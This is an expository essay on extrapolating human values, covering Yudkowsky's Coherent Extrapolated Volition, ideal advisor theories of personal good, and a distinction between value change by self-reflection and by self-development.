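# Reflection and self-development in the extrapolation of human values

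## What extrapolating someone's values means

Extrapolating a person's values means working out what she would want under better conditions than her present ones, such as having more facts or more time to think. Philosophers have used the idea since the nineteenth century to explain what makes something good for someone. Writers on artificial intelligence took it up to work out what goal to give a machine powerful enough to reshape the world. People's present wishes make a poor goal because people are often misinformed, hasty or conflicted. The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

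Yudkowsky's first example is Fred, who chooses between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it is there. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B doesn't help Fred by giving him box A. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, which he would have chosen had he known where the diamond was.

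Yudkowsky describes the problem with giving Fred box A in several ways. Fred would be disappointed. He would later wish he had taken B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and chose A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have picked B. These descriptions agree in the diamond case, but they can disagree in others. A drug may convince its user that taking it was an excellent idea, so he looks back with satisfaction even though it gave him nothing he had wanted beforehand. Yudkowsky raised such a case years later, in the comments under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. A version of himself addicted to heroin would think heroin was a wonderful idea, and he did not want that to count as a reason for giving him any.

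A harder question for Fred is what the code of a benevolent superintelligence (a machine far cleverer than any human) should look like. This Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so he would need more than one missing fact to answer it. He would need whole disciplines, new skills, answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. The education would take years, and Yudkowsky expects that different possible courses of Fred's life would lead to different designs. Yudkowsky also wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of the resulting future Freds. Still, today's Fred has wishes that are relevant to the design. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he may not know what a paperclip is.

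In both cases, some rule has to take Fred as he is and return what he would want. Yudkowsky calls this rule a "dynamic"; a plainer name is "extrapolation procedure". The values it returns are the person's idealised values. Yudkowsky points out that one could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads an answer off the waving leaves, so the name doesn't guarantee that the answer is what Fred would want. A procedure should be judged by which changes it makes to Fred and what justifies them.

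### The four conditions

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's procedure for extrapolating the values of humanity as a whole. An AI following it would act on what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together.

The case of the boxes is an example of knowing more. Yudkowsky later explained how this works with the example of a person who reaches for a glass of bleach, believing it to be water. The AI models how she decides, separates what she ultimately wants from what she believes about the world, and replaces her beliefs with its own better ones. It then runs the decision again, and she asks for water. The method works if wants and beliefs can be separated cleanly, and Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of a human being would be a very messy thing to extract them from.

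Thinking faster means thinking more about the same facts. Suppose someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week on the problem, she would see, and prefer, a simple way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking better, with more computing power or more neurons.

Yudkowsky returns to Fred to illustrate the wish to be a different person. Fred has now decided to murder Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred were reduced, he would repudiate the murder and look back at his earlier self with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The procedure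 reaches this result by changing Fred's feelings rather than by adding facts about Steve, and it justifies the change by Fred's own wish to feel differently.

The extrapolation includes the condition about growing up together because people form their views around other people. Extrapolating each person as if she had made all her decisions alone would not describe how anyone really develops, so the procedure has to model how people affect one another. Yudkowsky particularly wants it to capture the social forces that make people kinder, but allows that it may leave out others, such as the search for the most appealing trash television. Knowledge and thinking time mostly help a person reason from her current outlook, while becoming who she wished to be, among other people, seems to change the person doing the reasoning.

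"Coherent" adds a requirement that people's extrapolated values agree, though not by simple majority. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and settled one of 10 per cent. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives the example that nearly everyone, once extrapolated, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they would not agree on pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. Whether there is enough agreement to act on is an open question. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner of its own programme for AI that supports human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint.

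The Arbital page also revises the conditions for a single person, listing more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. It acknowledges that adding self-control raises a difficult question about which parts of a person ought to control which others.

### Why not a list of principles

A simpler plan would be to write down good moral principles and build a machine that follows them. Yudkowsky's main objection is that the people who write the list may be wrong, and the machine would then hold everybody to their mistake. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. Present values may also be mistaken. Yudkowsky recalls how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and supposes that some practice that now looks harmless will horrify later generations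 just as much. The Greeks needed a question whose answer could correct their values, and the conditions of CEV are an attempt to state one.

Lists also leave things out. Suppose human motivation were a sum of 245 components, $U_1(x)$ through $U_{245}(x)$. Ten commandments would at best give the machine rough versions of ten of them. It would pursue those ten and ignore the other 235, and might, for example, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. Yudkowsky thinks that in practice even the ten would not transfer correctly, because moral rules make sense to a reader who already has human emotions and fills in what the rules omit, and a machine built from scratch has nothing to fill the gaps with.

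He thinks programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else in writing the list. People who disagree about values might still agree on a method, much as two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron can both accept a machine that weighs the evidence by sound rules. The Arbital page acknowledges that this agreement is easier to reach before the machine has produced its answer.

These arguments count against fixing values in advance. They do less to show that the four conditions are the right ones, since somebody had to write those down too. Yudkowsky grants that the programmers' choice of starting definition will make a huge difference. He answers that CEV is only an "initial dynamic", a first procedure that humanity's extrapolated volition could rewrite or discard, and he adds safeguards around it. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to human aspirations, instead favours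 a few constraints that no volition could override. If an AI running CEV concluded that idealised humanity approves of some kindly deception, it would deceive people, but the paper argues that honesty should hold regardless. This brings back a short list of principles, as minimum requirements that limit people's wishes without replacing them.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how well an extrapolation went. He calls them ad hoc and expects something better to replace them.

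Spread is unpredictability. A school-leaver may become a contented nurse or a contented carpenter, depending on whom she happens to meet next year. An honest forecaster would predict what the school-leaver will want in ten years by giving a range of answers with a probability for each.

Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's values. For example, a father complains when his son calls every day and complains just as much when the calls stop. More information about the son will not help, because no pattern of calls satisfies the father.

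Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Suppose a diner orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts, to which he is allergic. He is a short distance from cancelling the order, because he would agree as soon as the waiter told him. A man who is bored by string quartets, but would love them after years of musical training, is at a medium distance from that preference, because he would need long education before the point became obvious to him in retrospect. At long distance, the present self finds the result completely incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

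Extrapolation can reduce spread while increasing distance. Someone who cannot decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person, so extrapolating her wish to be nicer reduces the spread but adds distance. Extrapolating such a wish can also increase spread, because a person unsure what kind of person to become is unsure about every later decision that depends on it. Yudkowsky places Fred's change of heart about Steve at medium distance, but suspects that if people routinely altered their own minds it would count as short, no more mysterious than regret over choosing the wrong box. Distance therefore depends on what the present self can understand. A long distance is a reason for caution about a result, but it does not show that the change behind it was for the worse.

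Yudkowsky would let people extrapolate one another's values only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thinks Fred's friends should accept his decision, because people extrapolate one another unreliably and are too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good.

### A theory of value and a thing to build

The idea of extrapolating someone's values descends from a philosophical view about what makes something good for a person. Henry Sidgwick suggested in 1874 that a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. John Rawls and John Harsanyi later gave their own versions. The LessWrong essay on ideal advisors, by crazy88 and a co-author, points out a flaw in the simple form of this view. Looking up the showing times is good for someone who wants to see a film, but her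 fully informed counterpart has no desire to look them up because she already knows them. Several philosophers therefore appeal to the advice of this counterpart, whom they call an ideal advisor, instead of her desires. The usual reference is Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* summarizes the account before attacking it: X is good for A if a fully rational and fully informed A would want the actual A to desire X.

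A more ambitious theory applies the same method to right and wrong. In the version on LessWrong's reference page on extrapolated volition, a person who asks what is right is asking what she would decide if she extended her present way of deciding with more knowledge, more arguments and better self-understanding. A pill that made her want to kill people would not make killing right, because the standard is extrapolated from the mind she has now, not the one the pill would give her.

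The same page lists reflective equilibrium among the theory's closest relatives. In this method, which in ethics is due mainly to Rawls, a person adjusts general principles and judgements about cases to each other until they agree. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium* that in the narrow form a person tidies up the judgements she starts with, while in the wide form she tests them against a broad range of rival principles, arguments and background theories, and may revise any of them. Philosophers disagree about how much weight the starting judgements keep. Some give them a presumption in their favour. On a "radical" reading there is no such presumption, and a person may undergo something like a conversion and end up with a quite different moral outlook.

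All of these are claims about what value is or how to justify beliefs about it, whereas CEV is a proposal about what to build. Crazy88 and the co-author observe that a definition of a person's good has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a technique for finding out what people value only needs to be accurate enough for its purpose. Accepting any of these claims therefore does not commit anyone to CEV, or vice versa. Yudkowsky writes that CEV has no moral authority and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match its output. Someone who believes in moral truths that hold whatever anyone wants could still favour CEV, on the ground that people who knew more and thought longer would find those truths. A convinced ideal-advisor theorist might refuse to let any machine act on the theory, and the Arbital page itself describes CEV as far too difficult a target for a first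 attempt at advanced AI.

The theory and the proposal share the problem of how far the idealised person may differ from the real one. Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, retells her example of a woman who freely points out her friends' failings. The woman's ideal advisor must feel for the friends to grasp how this affects them. But the woman herself may be unable to feel for them, and then it is unclear why she should care what such an advisor wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her to. Norlin answers that the objection applies only if the advisor knows everything about the options, rather than only what the woman is capable of knowing. But what she is capable of knowing depends on whether she has to stay as she is while she learns, so it remains open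 whether the idealised person is the present one, better informed, or someone she would have to become.

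## How self-reflection differs from self-development

Whether an idealised person is still the same person as the present one depends on which parts of her the extrapolation changes. The parts are what she knows or believes ($K$), what she values ($V$), and the dispositions and abilities with which she judges ($D$). $D$ includes how readily she changes her mind, how much inconsistency bothers her, whose suffering moves her, and how much she can keep in her head at once.

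Self-reflection uses a person's dispositions $D$ to change her beliefs $K$ and values $V$. She learns facts, weighs arguments and removes inconsistencies, and she accepts or rejects each step by standards she already has. Self-development is value change that comes from a change in $D$ itself. If $R_D(K, V)$ stands for the beliefs and values she reaches by thinking with dispositions $D$, then reflection takes her from $(K, V)$ to $R_D(K, V)$, and she can repeat it as often as she likes without changing $D$. Development replaces $D$ with some $D'$, after which the same facts and starting values may lead her to different beliefs and values, because $R_{D'}(K, V)$ need not equal $R_D(K, V)$.

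Suppose a woman gives money every year to a donkey sanctuary. She reads its accounts, finds that most of the money goes on advertising, and switches to a different sanctuary. This is reflection, because she already cared about donkeys and disliked waste. Later she spends two years nursing her father. She becomes more patient, quicker to notice when someone is in pain and less impressed by cleverness, and she starts giving to a hospice instead. This is self-development. She probably learnt some facts about hospices too, but if a friend had told her those facts before she nursed her father, she would have accepted them all and kept giving to the donkey sanctuary.

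One possible test is whether the person as she was before the change would reach the new value if she had the facts, the arguments and plenty of time, but kept the same dispositions and abilities. If so, the change was reflection, whereas it was development if her dispositions or abilities had to change first. Nobody can run this test on a living person, but someone could at least try it on the model of a person that an extrapolation procedure uses.

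Neither label is a standard term, and "self" only indicates whose values change. The woman, for example, did not set out to become more patient. The labels also don't imply approval, since someone who carefully applies cruel standards to new facts is still reflecting.

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) asks how anyone can acquire a truly new value through her own efforts, and discusses the related ideas of self-endorsement and self-cultivation. She observes that a feminist may conclude, given her other commitments, that she ought to value some form of political activism she doesn't care about. Her judgement about what she ought to value has changed, but she doesn't yet value it. So reflection can change $K$ without changing $V$. Whether she comes to value the activism depends on what sort of person she is.

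### Sorting the conditions of CEV

The first of CEV's four conditions, that people knew more, is reflection. When Fred learns where the diamond is, he wants box B because of a wish he already had. But this condition can also involve $D$. Yudkowsky describes a more stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but who would still be indignant on finding box A empty. An AI could insert the diamond's location directly into its model of this Fred, and Yudkowsky does describe extrapolation as inserting new knowledge. But the modeled Fred who then asks for box B holds a belief that the real Fred would have resisted. Adding knowledge is pure reflection only if the person would have accepted it on seeing the evidence.

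Being "more the people we wished we were" is development, since it alters feelings, impulses and character. It is easy to mistake for reflection because the change follows a wish the person already has. A jealous man's wish to be less jealous is one of his present values, and he may well have reached it through reflection. Becoming less jealous is a further change, and he makes any later decisions as a less jealous man.

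Yudkowsky considers building the improvement into the procedure by having it extrapolate people's compassion without their hatred. He rejects this shortcut because somebody would first have to decide that compassion is better than hatred. He would rather extrapolate people's own ability to make that decision, as part of their wish to be better people. This is still development, but it is subject to the person's present judgement.

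The condition that people "thought faster" covers both reflection and self-development. An extra week with the ropes and the banana is reflection, because it gives the same mind more time. But Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for extra neurons. These may only save time. If a woman would have found the same answer with a pencil and an extra decade, her new view counts as reflection under the test. Perhaps, though, the larger brain lets her see a conflict between two of her values that she could never have kept in mind together, however long she tried. In that case her abilities have changed, and a different judge has reached the new view. A designer would have to decide between these two cases.

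Growing up farther together also combines self-reflection with self-development. Other people supply facts and arguments, which a person can judge by her existing standards. They also change her dispositions, for example by making her more trusting, more easily ashamed, or braver. Someone who argues about prisons with a former prisoner at a public meeting may hear things that change her mind. If she married a former prisoner, she would probably hear the same things, but over the years the way she judges them would also change. Yudkowsky's description of what he would like to approximate includes watching what a person's opinion would be after she had grown up for fifty years, and few people's dispositions stay the same for that long.

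The revised conditions on the Arbital page draw these distinctions differently but no more clearly. Perfect self-knowledge belongs with reflection, while better self-control is a change in $D$. The page also mentions a better ability to modify oneself, which is a stranger addition because it gives a person the means to carry out any further development she decides on.

Yudkowsky expects the different conditions to settle different disagreements, so a cautious designer who kept only the conditions that involve reflection might leave some unsettled. More knowledge would settle disagreements that rest on wrong guesses about facts, and better thinking would settle those that come from poor solutions to problems. But some disagreements come from impulses that would play a smaller part in the people we wished we were. For example, two neighbours might know the same facts about their boundary, have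 thought about it for years, and still quarrel out of spite. More information about the boundary may not help unless at least one of them becomes less spiteful.

### Ammann's three kinds of value change

In *Premise one*, Ammann (2023) argues that human values really do change over a lifetime and offers another way to classify these changes. Value refinement makes a value the person already has more detailed. For example, Clara used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks that it also rules out misleading people without saying anything false. Value development adds a new value without removing the others, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. Value replacement substitutes a new value for an old one on the same issue, as when Anna, who used to eat meat, becomes a vegetarian because she has changed her mind about the moral standing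 of animals. Ammann does not claim that the three kinds exclude one another or cover every case.

Ammann's "value development" differs from self-development. Ammann sorts changes by what happens to a person's stock of values, whereas reflection and self-development differ in what causes the change. Clara's refinement looks like typical reflection. She thinks about a salesman who deceives his customers with a true but misleading remark, notices that she objects to him for the same reason she objects to liars, and widens her rule. But she might have reached the same rule after a friend deceived her that way and left her permanently sensitive to it. Anna may have read about the mental lives of pigs and applied a principle about suffering that she already held, or she may have spent a summer working on a farm and become more tender-hearted. Bob's case is the hardest to explain as pure reflection.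 Arguments might convince him that compassion is worth having, but like Callard's feminist, he would then have a judgement about what to value without yet having the value.

Ammann also sets two conditions for a change of values to count as genuine. It must make a substantial difference to how the person reasons and behaves, and her values must have been able to develop differently. Clara, for example, could have refined her idea of honesty by making an exception for white lies, or by asking how much effort she must make to avoid misleading people. If only one outcome had been possible, Ammann thinks one could object that nothing had changed and a hidden value had merely unfolded.

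By this standard, much reflection changes no values. In Ammann's example, which is similar to Fred's boxes, someone wants a yellow box because she thinks it has chocolates in it, and loses interest when she learns that it is empty. She still likes chocolate as much as before. Reflection therefore ranges from correcting a mistake about a box to filling in a vague ideal in one of several reasonable ways. Where the person's standards leave several ways open, holding $D$ fixed does not by itself determine what she will end up valuing.

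### Hard cases

The case of Fred and Steve looks like development, since the procedure rules out the murder by reducing Fred's hatred. Reflection could also achieve part of this. If somebody showed Fred that hatred was his real motive, and he accepted this, he would condemn the murder because he believes that hatred never justifies killing. But he would still hate Steve as much as ever, and he might still want him dead, just as people can want cigarettes after deciding they shouldn't smoke.

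Another way to deal with Fred's hatred is to discount it without imagining a Fred who lacks it. Yudkowsky wants the procedure to establish whether Fred would like a given desire included in his volition before working out what that volition favours, so the procedure could leave the hatred out. Informing Fred, discounting his hatred and diminishing it may all rule out the murder, but only diminishing it is development. The three could still lead to different outcomes for Steve. A well-informed Fred who still hates Steve might want him to move to another island, while a Fred who has stopped hating him might want to make peace.

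Yudkowsky also does not accept Fred's wish to be free of hatred as it stands. Fred hopes to grow into "a celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody, but celestial beings are a myth among his people. The procedure therefore has to check, using a model of Fred, that he would keep the wish after learning this, and in the example the wish grows stronger over the years. The procedure thus corrects the wish by reflection before using it to justify a change in Fred's feelings.

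A six-month-old infant has hungers and comforts but hardly any standards, and it has no ambition to become an adult. Yudkowsky writes that the idea that it is destined to become one comes only from its genes and its parents. He uses infants to explain why he would not begin by giving each individual whatever they would want under their own extrapolated volition. If an AI gave the infant more knowledge and thinking power and followed only the infant's volition, the result might be a kind of super-infant, very capable but nothing like a grown human being.

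Reflection can do little for an infant, who has not much $D$ to work with. Nearly everything that turns a baby into an adult is development, and it comes from outside. Ammann is not convinced that even older children already have their adult values in latent form. A child's early feelings make some adult values more likely than others but don't determine them. For example, a child who hates all violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that a state strong enough to keep the peace is the best protection against violence.

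Yudkowsky would leave the decision about how infants should develop to humanity's combined volition. He thinks it might require every mind to reach some satisfactory state before choosing how to develop further, so a six-year-old would first have to become an eighteen-year-old. He admits that a later civilisation might see nothing wrong with super-infants and ask who we are to judge them. Still, he thinks diverting infants from becoming human would mean following a philosophy to a disastrous conclusion. If he is right, some development is worth having even when the person had no prior wish for it.

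The man from the last section, who is bored by string quartets but would love them after years of training, raises a different difficulty. On one view, the training would not change his values. He always wanted pleasure and would merely have found a new way to get it, much as someone might find out which box the chocolates are in. Ammann discusses the same argument about Garry, who learns to love poetry, and objects that it explains too much. One can always invent a deeper, fixed value to account for any change, and knowing that Garry seeks pleasure does not help predict whether he will ever like jazz.

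The test gives another reason for doubt. Suppose pleasure is the man's only basic value, and he is told before his training that quartets give great pleasure to people who can follow them. He may believe this completely and still be bored on Thursday evening, because quartets do not yet give him pleasure. Training his ear changes his abilities to hear and enjoy the music, so his new love of quartets comes from development even if his wish for pleasure stayed the same. Some of the training only gives him information, such as when he learns to expect the opening tune to return.

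Vivid films are harder to classify. Suppose a councillor has read a report on a village that floods every few winters and has voted against paying for a sea wall. Then she watches a film about the village and changes her vote, although the film contains no facts that weren't in the report. She may have believed all along that lives matter more than the cost of a wall, but skimmed the page about the drownings. In that case she has reflected, because the film drew her attention to something that was already decisive by her own standards, and rereading the report more slowly would have had the same effect. If the film instead left her more easily moved by people in danger, so that she now votes differently on road safety and hospital beds as well, she has developed. If the effect wears off by the next morning, it may have been only a mood, and the procedure's designer would have to decide whether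 to count a vote she cast in that mood.

A drug that permanently increased empathy would act on $D$ directly, without any fact or argument, so any resulting change in her values would be development. This holds whether she wanted the drug, as Fred might, or was given it without her knowledge. The same is true of a drug that increased cruelty, since it too would alter the judge. Ammann argues that some value changes are legitimate and others are not, but that is a separate question from whether a change is reflection or development.

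A temporary dose of an empathy drug is harder to classify. Suppose that for one evening a man feels keenly how his teasing hurts his brother. The next morning the empathy has gone, but he remembers what he noticed, judges by his ordinary standards that hurting his brother is wrong, and stops teasing him. The drug temporarily changed how he judged, but the lasting change counts as reflection, based on evidence he could gather only in an altered state. An extrapolation procedure might use development in this way, as a source of information for a person who then returns to her usual self. It would have to check that she accepts the evidence by her usual standards and not because the drug is still affecting her.

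### Is it only a difference of degree?

A good objection to this distinction is that reflection also changes the person who reflects, so what looks like reflection is really a limited form of self-development. What people know, what they value and how they judge are not neatly separate. Someone who spends ten years weighing moral arguments gets better at weighing them, but she may also become more patient with opponents, more rigid, or fonder of tidy theories. New concepts change what she notices. She may even use her standards to revise those same standards, for example by deciding that she has worried too much about consistency.

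Much of the objection is right. It can be put in the earlier notation by letting $t$ count the steps of an extrapolation:

$$(K_{t+1}, V_{t+1}) = R_{D_t}(K_t, V_t), \qquad D_{t+1} = G(D_t, K_t, V_t)$$

Here $G$ is the rule by which the person's dispositions and abilities, $D$, change from one step to the next. In pure reflection, $G$ leaves $D$ unchanged. The objection is that in living people $G$ always changes $D$ at least slightly, and this seems true. But a procedure for extrapolating people needs some $G$, even if it is only the rule "change nothing". Even though the change comes in degrees, the designers still have to decide which dispositions to hold fixed, which to let vary and what makes them vary.

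Yudkowsky suggests that the AI model what a person would think after sitting down to think for a year. A real woman who spent a year in a room thinking about her values would become lonely and tired, and perhaps a little obsessive, and this might affect her conclusions. If the model includes these effects, it includes some self-development, although Yudkowsky seems to ask only for reflection. If it leaves them out, it describes a woman who can think for a year without being changed by the experience. There may be good reasons to prefer her conclusions, but no actual person thinks like that, so somebody has to choose to model her that way.

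Yudkowsky does suggest a rule for the part of $D$ that people call wisdom. One can start by asking how a person would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster. He points out that asking how she would define it if she were wiser is circular, like asking what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. The procedure can then model a version of her who is wiser by her first definition, get a better definition from this wiser self, and repeat, keeping track of how far it has moved from the starting point. In each round the person chooses a change of character by reflecting, and the changed person does the reflecting in the next round, so the original person chooses only the first definition.

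## The argument that reflection is enough

The woman who nursed her father may be glad of her new patience, but she never asked for it. If an extrapolation procedure had predicted the change and given her money to the hospice two years early, she could have complained that it was following somebody else's wishes. The case for relying on self-reflection alone turns this complaint into an argument with three premises:

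1. A standard has authority over a person only if it rests on what she already cares about.
2. Reflection revises her values only by reasons she already accepts.
3. Self-development changes what she accepts as a reason.

The conclusion is that only the results of reflection speak for her.

Philosophers who ground a person's good in her desires usually start from something like the first premise. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds the link between people's good and their motivations undeniably attractive, and asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if the two had no connection. Supposing that everyone also desires to pursue her own good, whatever it turns out to be, leaves it just as puzzling why she would have that desire. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a similar intuition, that the goals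 by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it. For example, a beekeeper whose life was judged by the number of languages she had learnt might score very badly and have no reason to mind.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the premises. Fred's wish to stop hating Steve is one of the things he already cares about, and acting on it would change what he accepts as a reason. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu defends counting such wishes, arguing that a person's ideals are among her motives even when they conflict with the others. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that approving a change of character does not give authority to the decisions one would make afterwards. This is somewhat plausible. A jealous man who wants to be less jealous has not agreed to whatever a less jealous man would decide about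 his marriage or his job. But someone who agrees to read a charity's accounts has not agreed in advance to whatever she concludes from them either. A defender of the argument has to say that the accounts are different because their reader will judge them by her current standards.

### Starting from present motives

Four philosophers worked out what it might mean to correct a person's desires while keeping them hers. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons*, asks for the least correction. He holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from motives she has now. In his best-known case, a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it contains petrol. He has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic, because he would not want to drink it if he knew what it was. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism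 and Idealization* that Williams requires only that the person have no false beliefs, not that she know everything. Her reasons must be able to move her, but she may fail to act on them. Williams also lets deliberation include imagining what an option would be like, which can produce a new desire, provided that her present motives lead to it.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, and nobody tells her what she ought to want. Suppose a man has refused fish since he was six, when he ate haddock and then felt sick on a ferry because of the waves. Now, whenever someone offers him fish, he pictures the waves, and his sister, who ate the same haddock on dry land and felt fine. Brandt would call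 the man's aversion irrational if it faded after some months of this and rational if it survived, however odd it looked, because he sets no limits on what a rational desire may be for.

The critical study *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that this process is conditioning rather than reasoning. It weakens associations from childhood and trains the man to tell similar things apart, so at best it separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. The objection is a good one, and it makes Brandt's account doubtful support for the view that reflection works only through reasons the person accepts. The man in the example accepted on the first evening that the haddock was not to blame, but he kept refusing it until repetition removed the aversion. Repetition might equally remove a desire he had no reason to lose. A widower who vividly pictured his wife's faults every evening might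 stop missing her, even though he had always known about them and never thought they were a reason to stop.

Railton's ideal advisor knows more than Williams's deliberator, since he is fully and vividly informed about his own nature as well as his circumstances. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating". According to Sobel, Railton thought his account met this requirement because a person's own motives respond when he sees his options more accurately, so the result is connected to him even if he does not want it yet.

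Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) treats the idealised self's wishes as advice. For Smith, a fully rational self is informed and has also tried to fit her desires into a coherent whole, much as someone seeking reflective equilibrium does with her moral judgements. She may advise something quite different from what she would do herself. For example, the fully rational version of a gambler could have dinner with her friends at the casino and go home afterwards, but she would advise the actual gambler, who can't walk past a roulette table, to eat somewhere else.

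### Two lives and one judge

An advisor who knows everything relevant must know what it would be like to live each of the person's possible lives. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes an ideal viewpoint from which someone could take in all these lives at once, but argues that nobody could have it and still be the right judge. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already called the approach unworkable on similar grounds.

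In Norlin's retelling of Rosati's argument, a person can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without this problem, because tasting one does not change her tastes, whereas choosing a life often does. Rosati contrasts a life of sympathetic attention to others with one of resolute obtuseness. Choosing either life means developing certain sensibilities or suppressing them.

Consider Hanna, who is twenty-two and could either enter a silent convent or join her uncle's auction house. To compare the two lives by experience, she might spend forty years in the convent and then forty at the auction house. But after decades of silence she would probably find the auction house unbearably loud, though she might have loved it at twenty-two. Starting with the auction house would spoil the convent for her instead. In a smaller example from Sobel, a person can't compare her possible first kisses by trying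 them all, because after one of them none of the others would be a first kiss.

Sobel therefore considers a version with amnesia. Hanna lives one life, forgets it, lives the other as if for the first time, and then gets both sets of memories back. Now she remembers that the silence seemed full of meaning and that the bidding thrilled her. But remembering a life can be very different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has since changed. Sobel doubts that she could judge either life properly from her memories. He also worries that the experience might drive her mad.

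In the notation of the previous section, Hanna's verdict is $R_D(K, V)$, where $K$ now includes both sets of memories, and it is unclear which $D$ to use. With a nun's dispositions, she might think the auctioneer had wasted her life, and with an auctioneer's dispositions, she might think the same of the nun. Her original dispositions seem fairer, but eighty years of memories would almost certainly change them. Rosati concludes that an advisor who could appreciate every life from within would have to change so completely from one to the next that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

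This is more than a practical difficulty for the view that reflection is enough, because if Hanna must become a nun to find out what being a nun is like, she cannot get the facts without self-development. Adding knowledge while holding $D$ fixed would then be impossible for decisions that shape a life, although it would still work for choices about boxes, bottles and charity accounts. Sobel suspects that our limitations help make us able to value things as we do. Murphy (1999) compares this with the familiar complaint that the imaginary people who choose principles of justice in Rawls's theory are too detached from any particular situation to choose anything.

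One natural reply, which Norlin makes, is to ask for an advisor with less information. Norlin adds that Rosati never quite demonstrates that a fully informed advisor is impossible. In *Against utilitarianism*, an essay on LessWrong, Gwern argues that Sobel relies on a hidden premise that the judge must never make a mistake, which hardly any moral theory could satisfy. If the judge may occasionally be wrong, she may also work from incomplete information. Gwern also cites theses by Stephen Campbell, who accepts rankings that are accurate but not perfectly precise, and Anton Tupa, who doubts that assessing a life requires knowing what it feels like.

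These replies succeed where the lives differ greatly in quality. A commenter on Gwern's essay gives the example of Alice, who spends a day reading a good book, and Bob, who spends it being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both days to know which was better. But Hanna's two lives might both be good. Even with precise measurements, she would measure them differently depending on which one she had lived. Her case better fits another commenter's suggestion that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some the other, perhaps neither life is better for that person. A correct account of Hanna's good could then still leave the question open.

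### What advice can settle

Railton and Smith could object that the advisor is saying what she wants for the actual Hanna, who is twenty-two and has lived neither life, rather than choosing a life for herself. This does remove one source of error. If the advisor picked up a passion for antique clocks in the saleroom, she need not want the actual Hanna, who finds them dull, to own one. She may also see that Hanna needs something she no longer needs herself, such as a week at the convent before deciding.

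However, the advisor still has to decide which life would be better for Hanna. If she uses the standards she acquired by living both, Hanna can ask why she should care about them, just as Rosati's woman without empathy can ask why she should care what an empathetic advisor wants. If she uses Hanna's present standards, Hanna has a reason to listen, but those standards may not favour either life. The advisor could report that Hanna would be content in either the convent or the auction house, by the standards she would acquire there, which is useful to know but isn't a recommendation. The appeal to advice therefore solves the problem that advisor and advisee have different needs, but not that they may have different values.

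Sobel also fears that an advisor used to near-perfection might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Someone looking ahead to life after a severe brain injury might make a similar mistake, because she would compare that life with the one she has now instead of asking whether it was good in itself. Gwern dismisses the fear because he thinks it ascribes human weaknesses to an ideal judge. This objection is fair if the advisor is ideal by definition, but an extrapolation procedure would start from a model of a real human being, who might well have such weaknesses.

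### A parliament of selves

crazy88 and the co-author of the essay on ideal advisors ask how much of this applies to the extrapolation of a single person's values, which they call Personal CEV. They think that most of it does. Sobel's complaint of "too many voices" carries over directly. Hanna's outlook changes with time, so her idealised self of today may disagree with her idealised self of next year. Choosing one moment seems arbitrary, combining the moments requires some way of weighing them, and it would take an argument to show that they all agree. The difficulties with amnesia also carry over if the procedure has to give one simulated person many lives. Requiring the simulated person to stay sane may not help, since perhaps nobody similar enough to Hanna to speak for her could survive the process sane.

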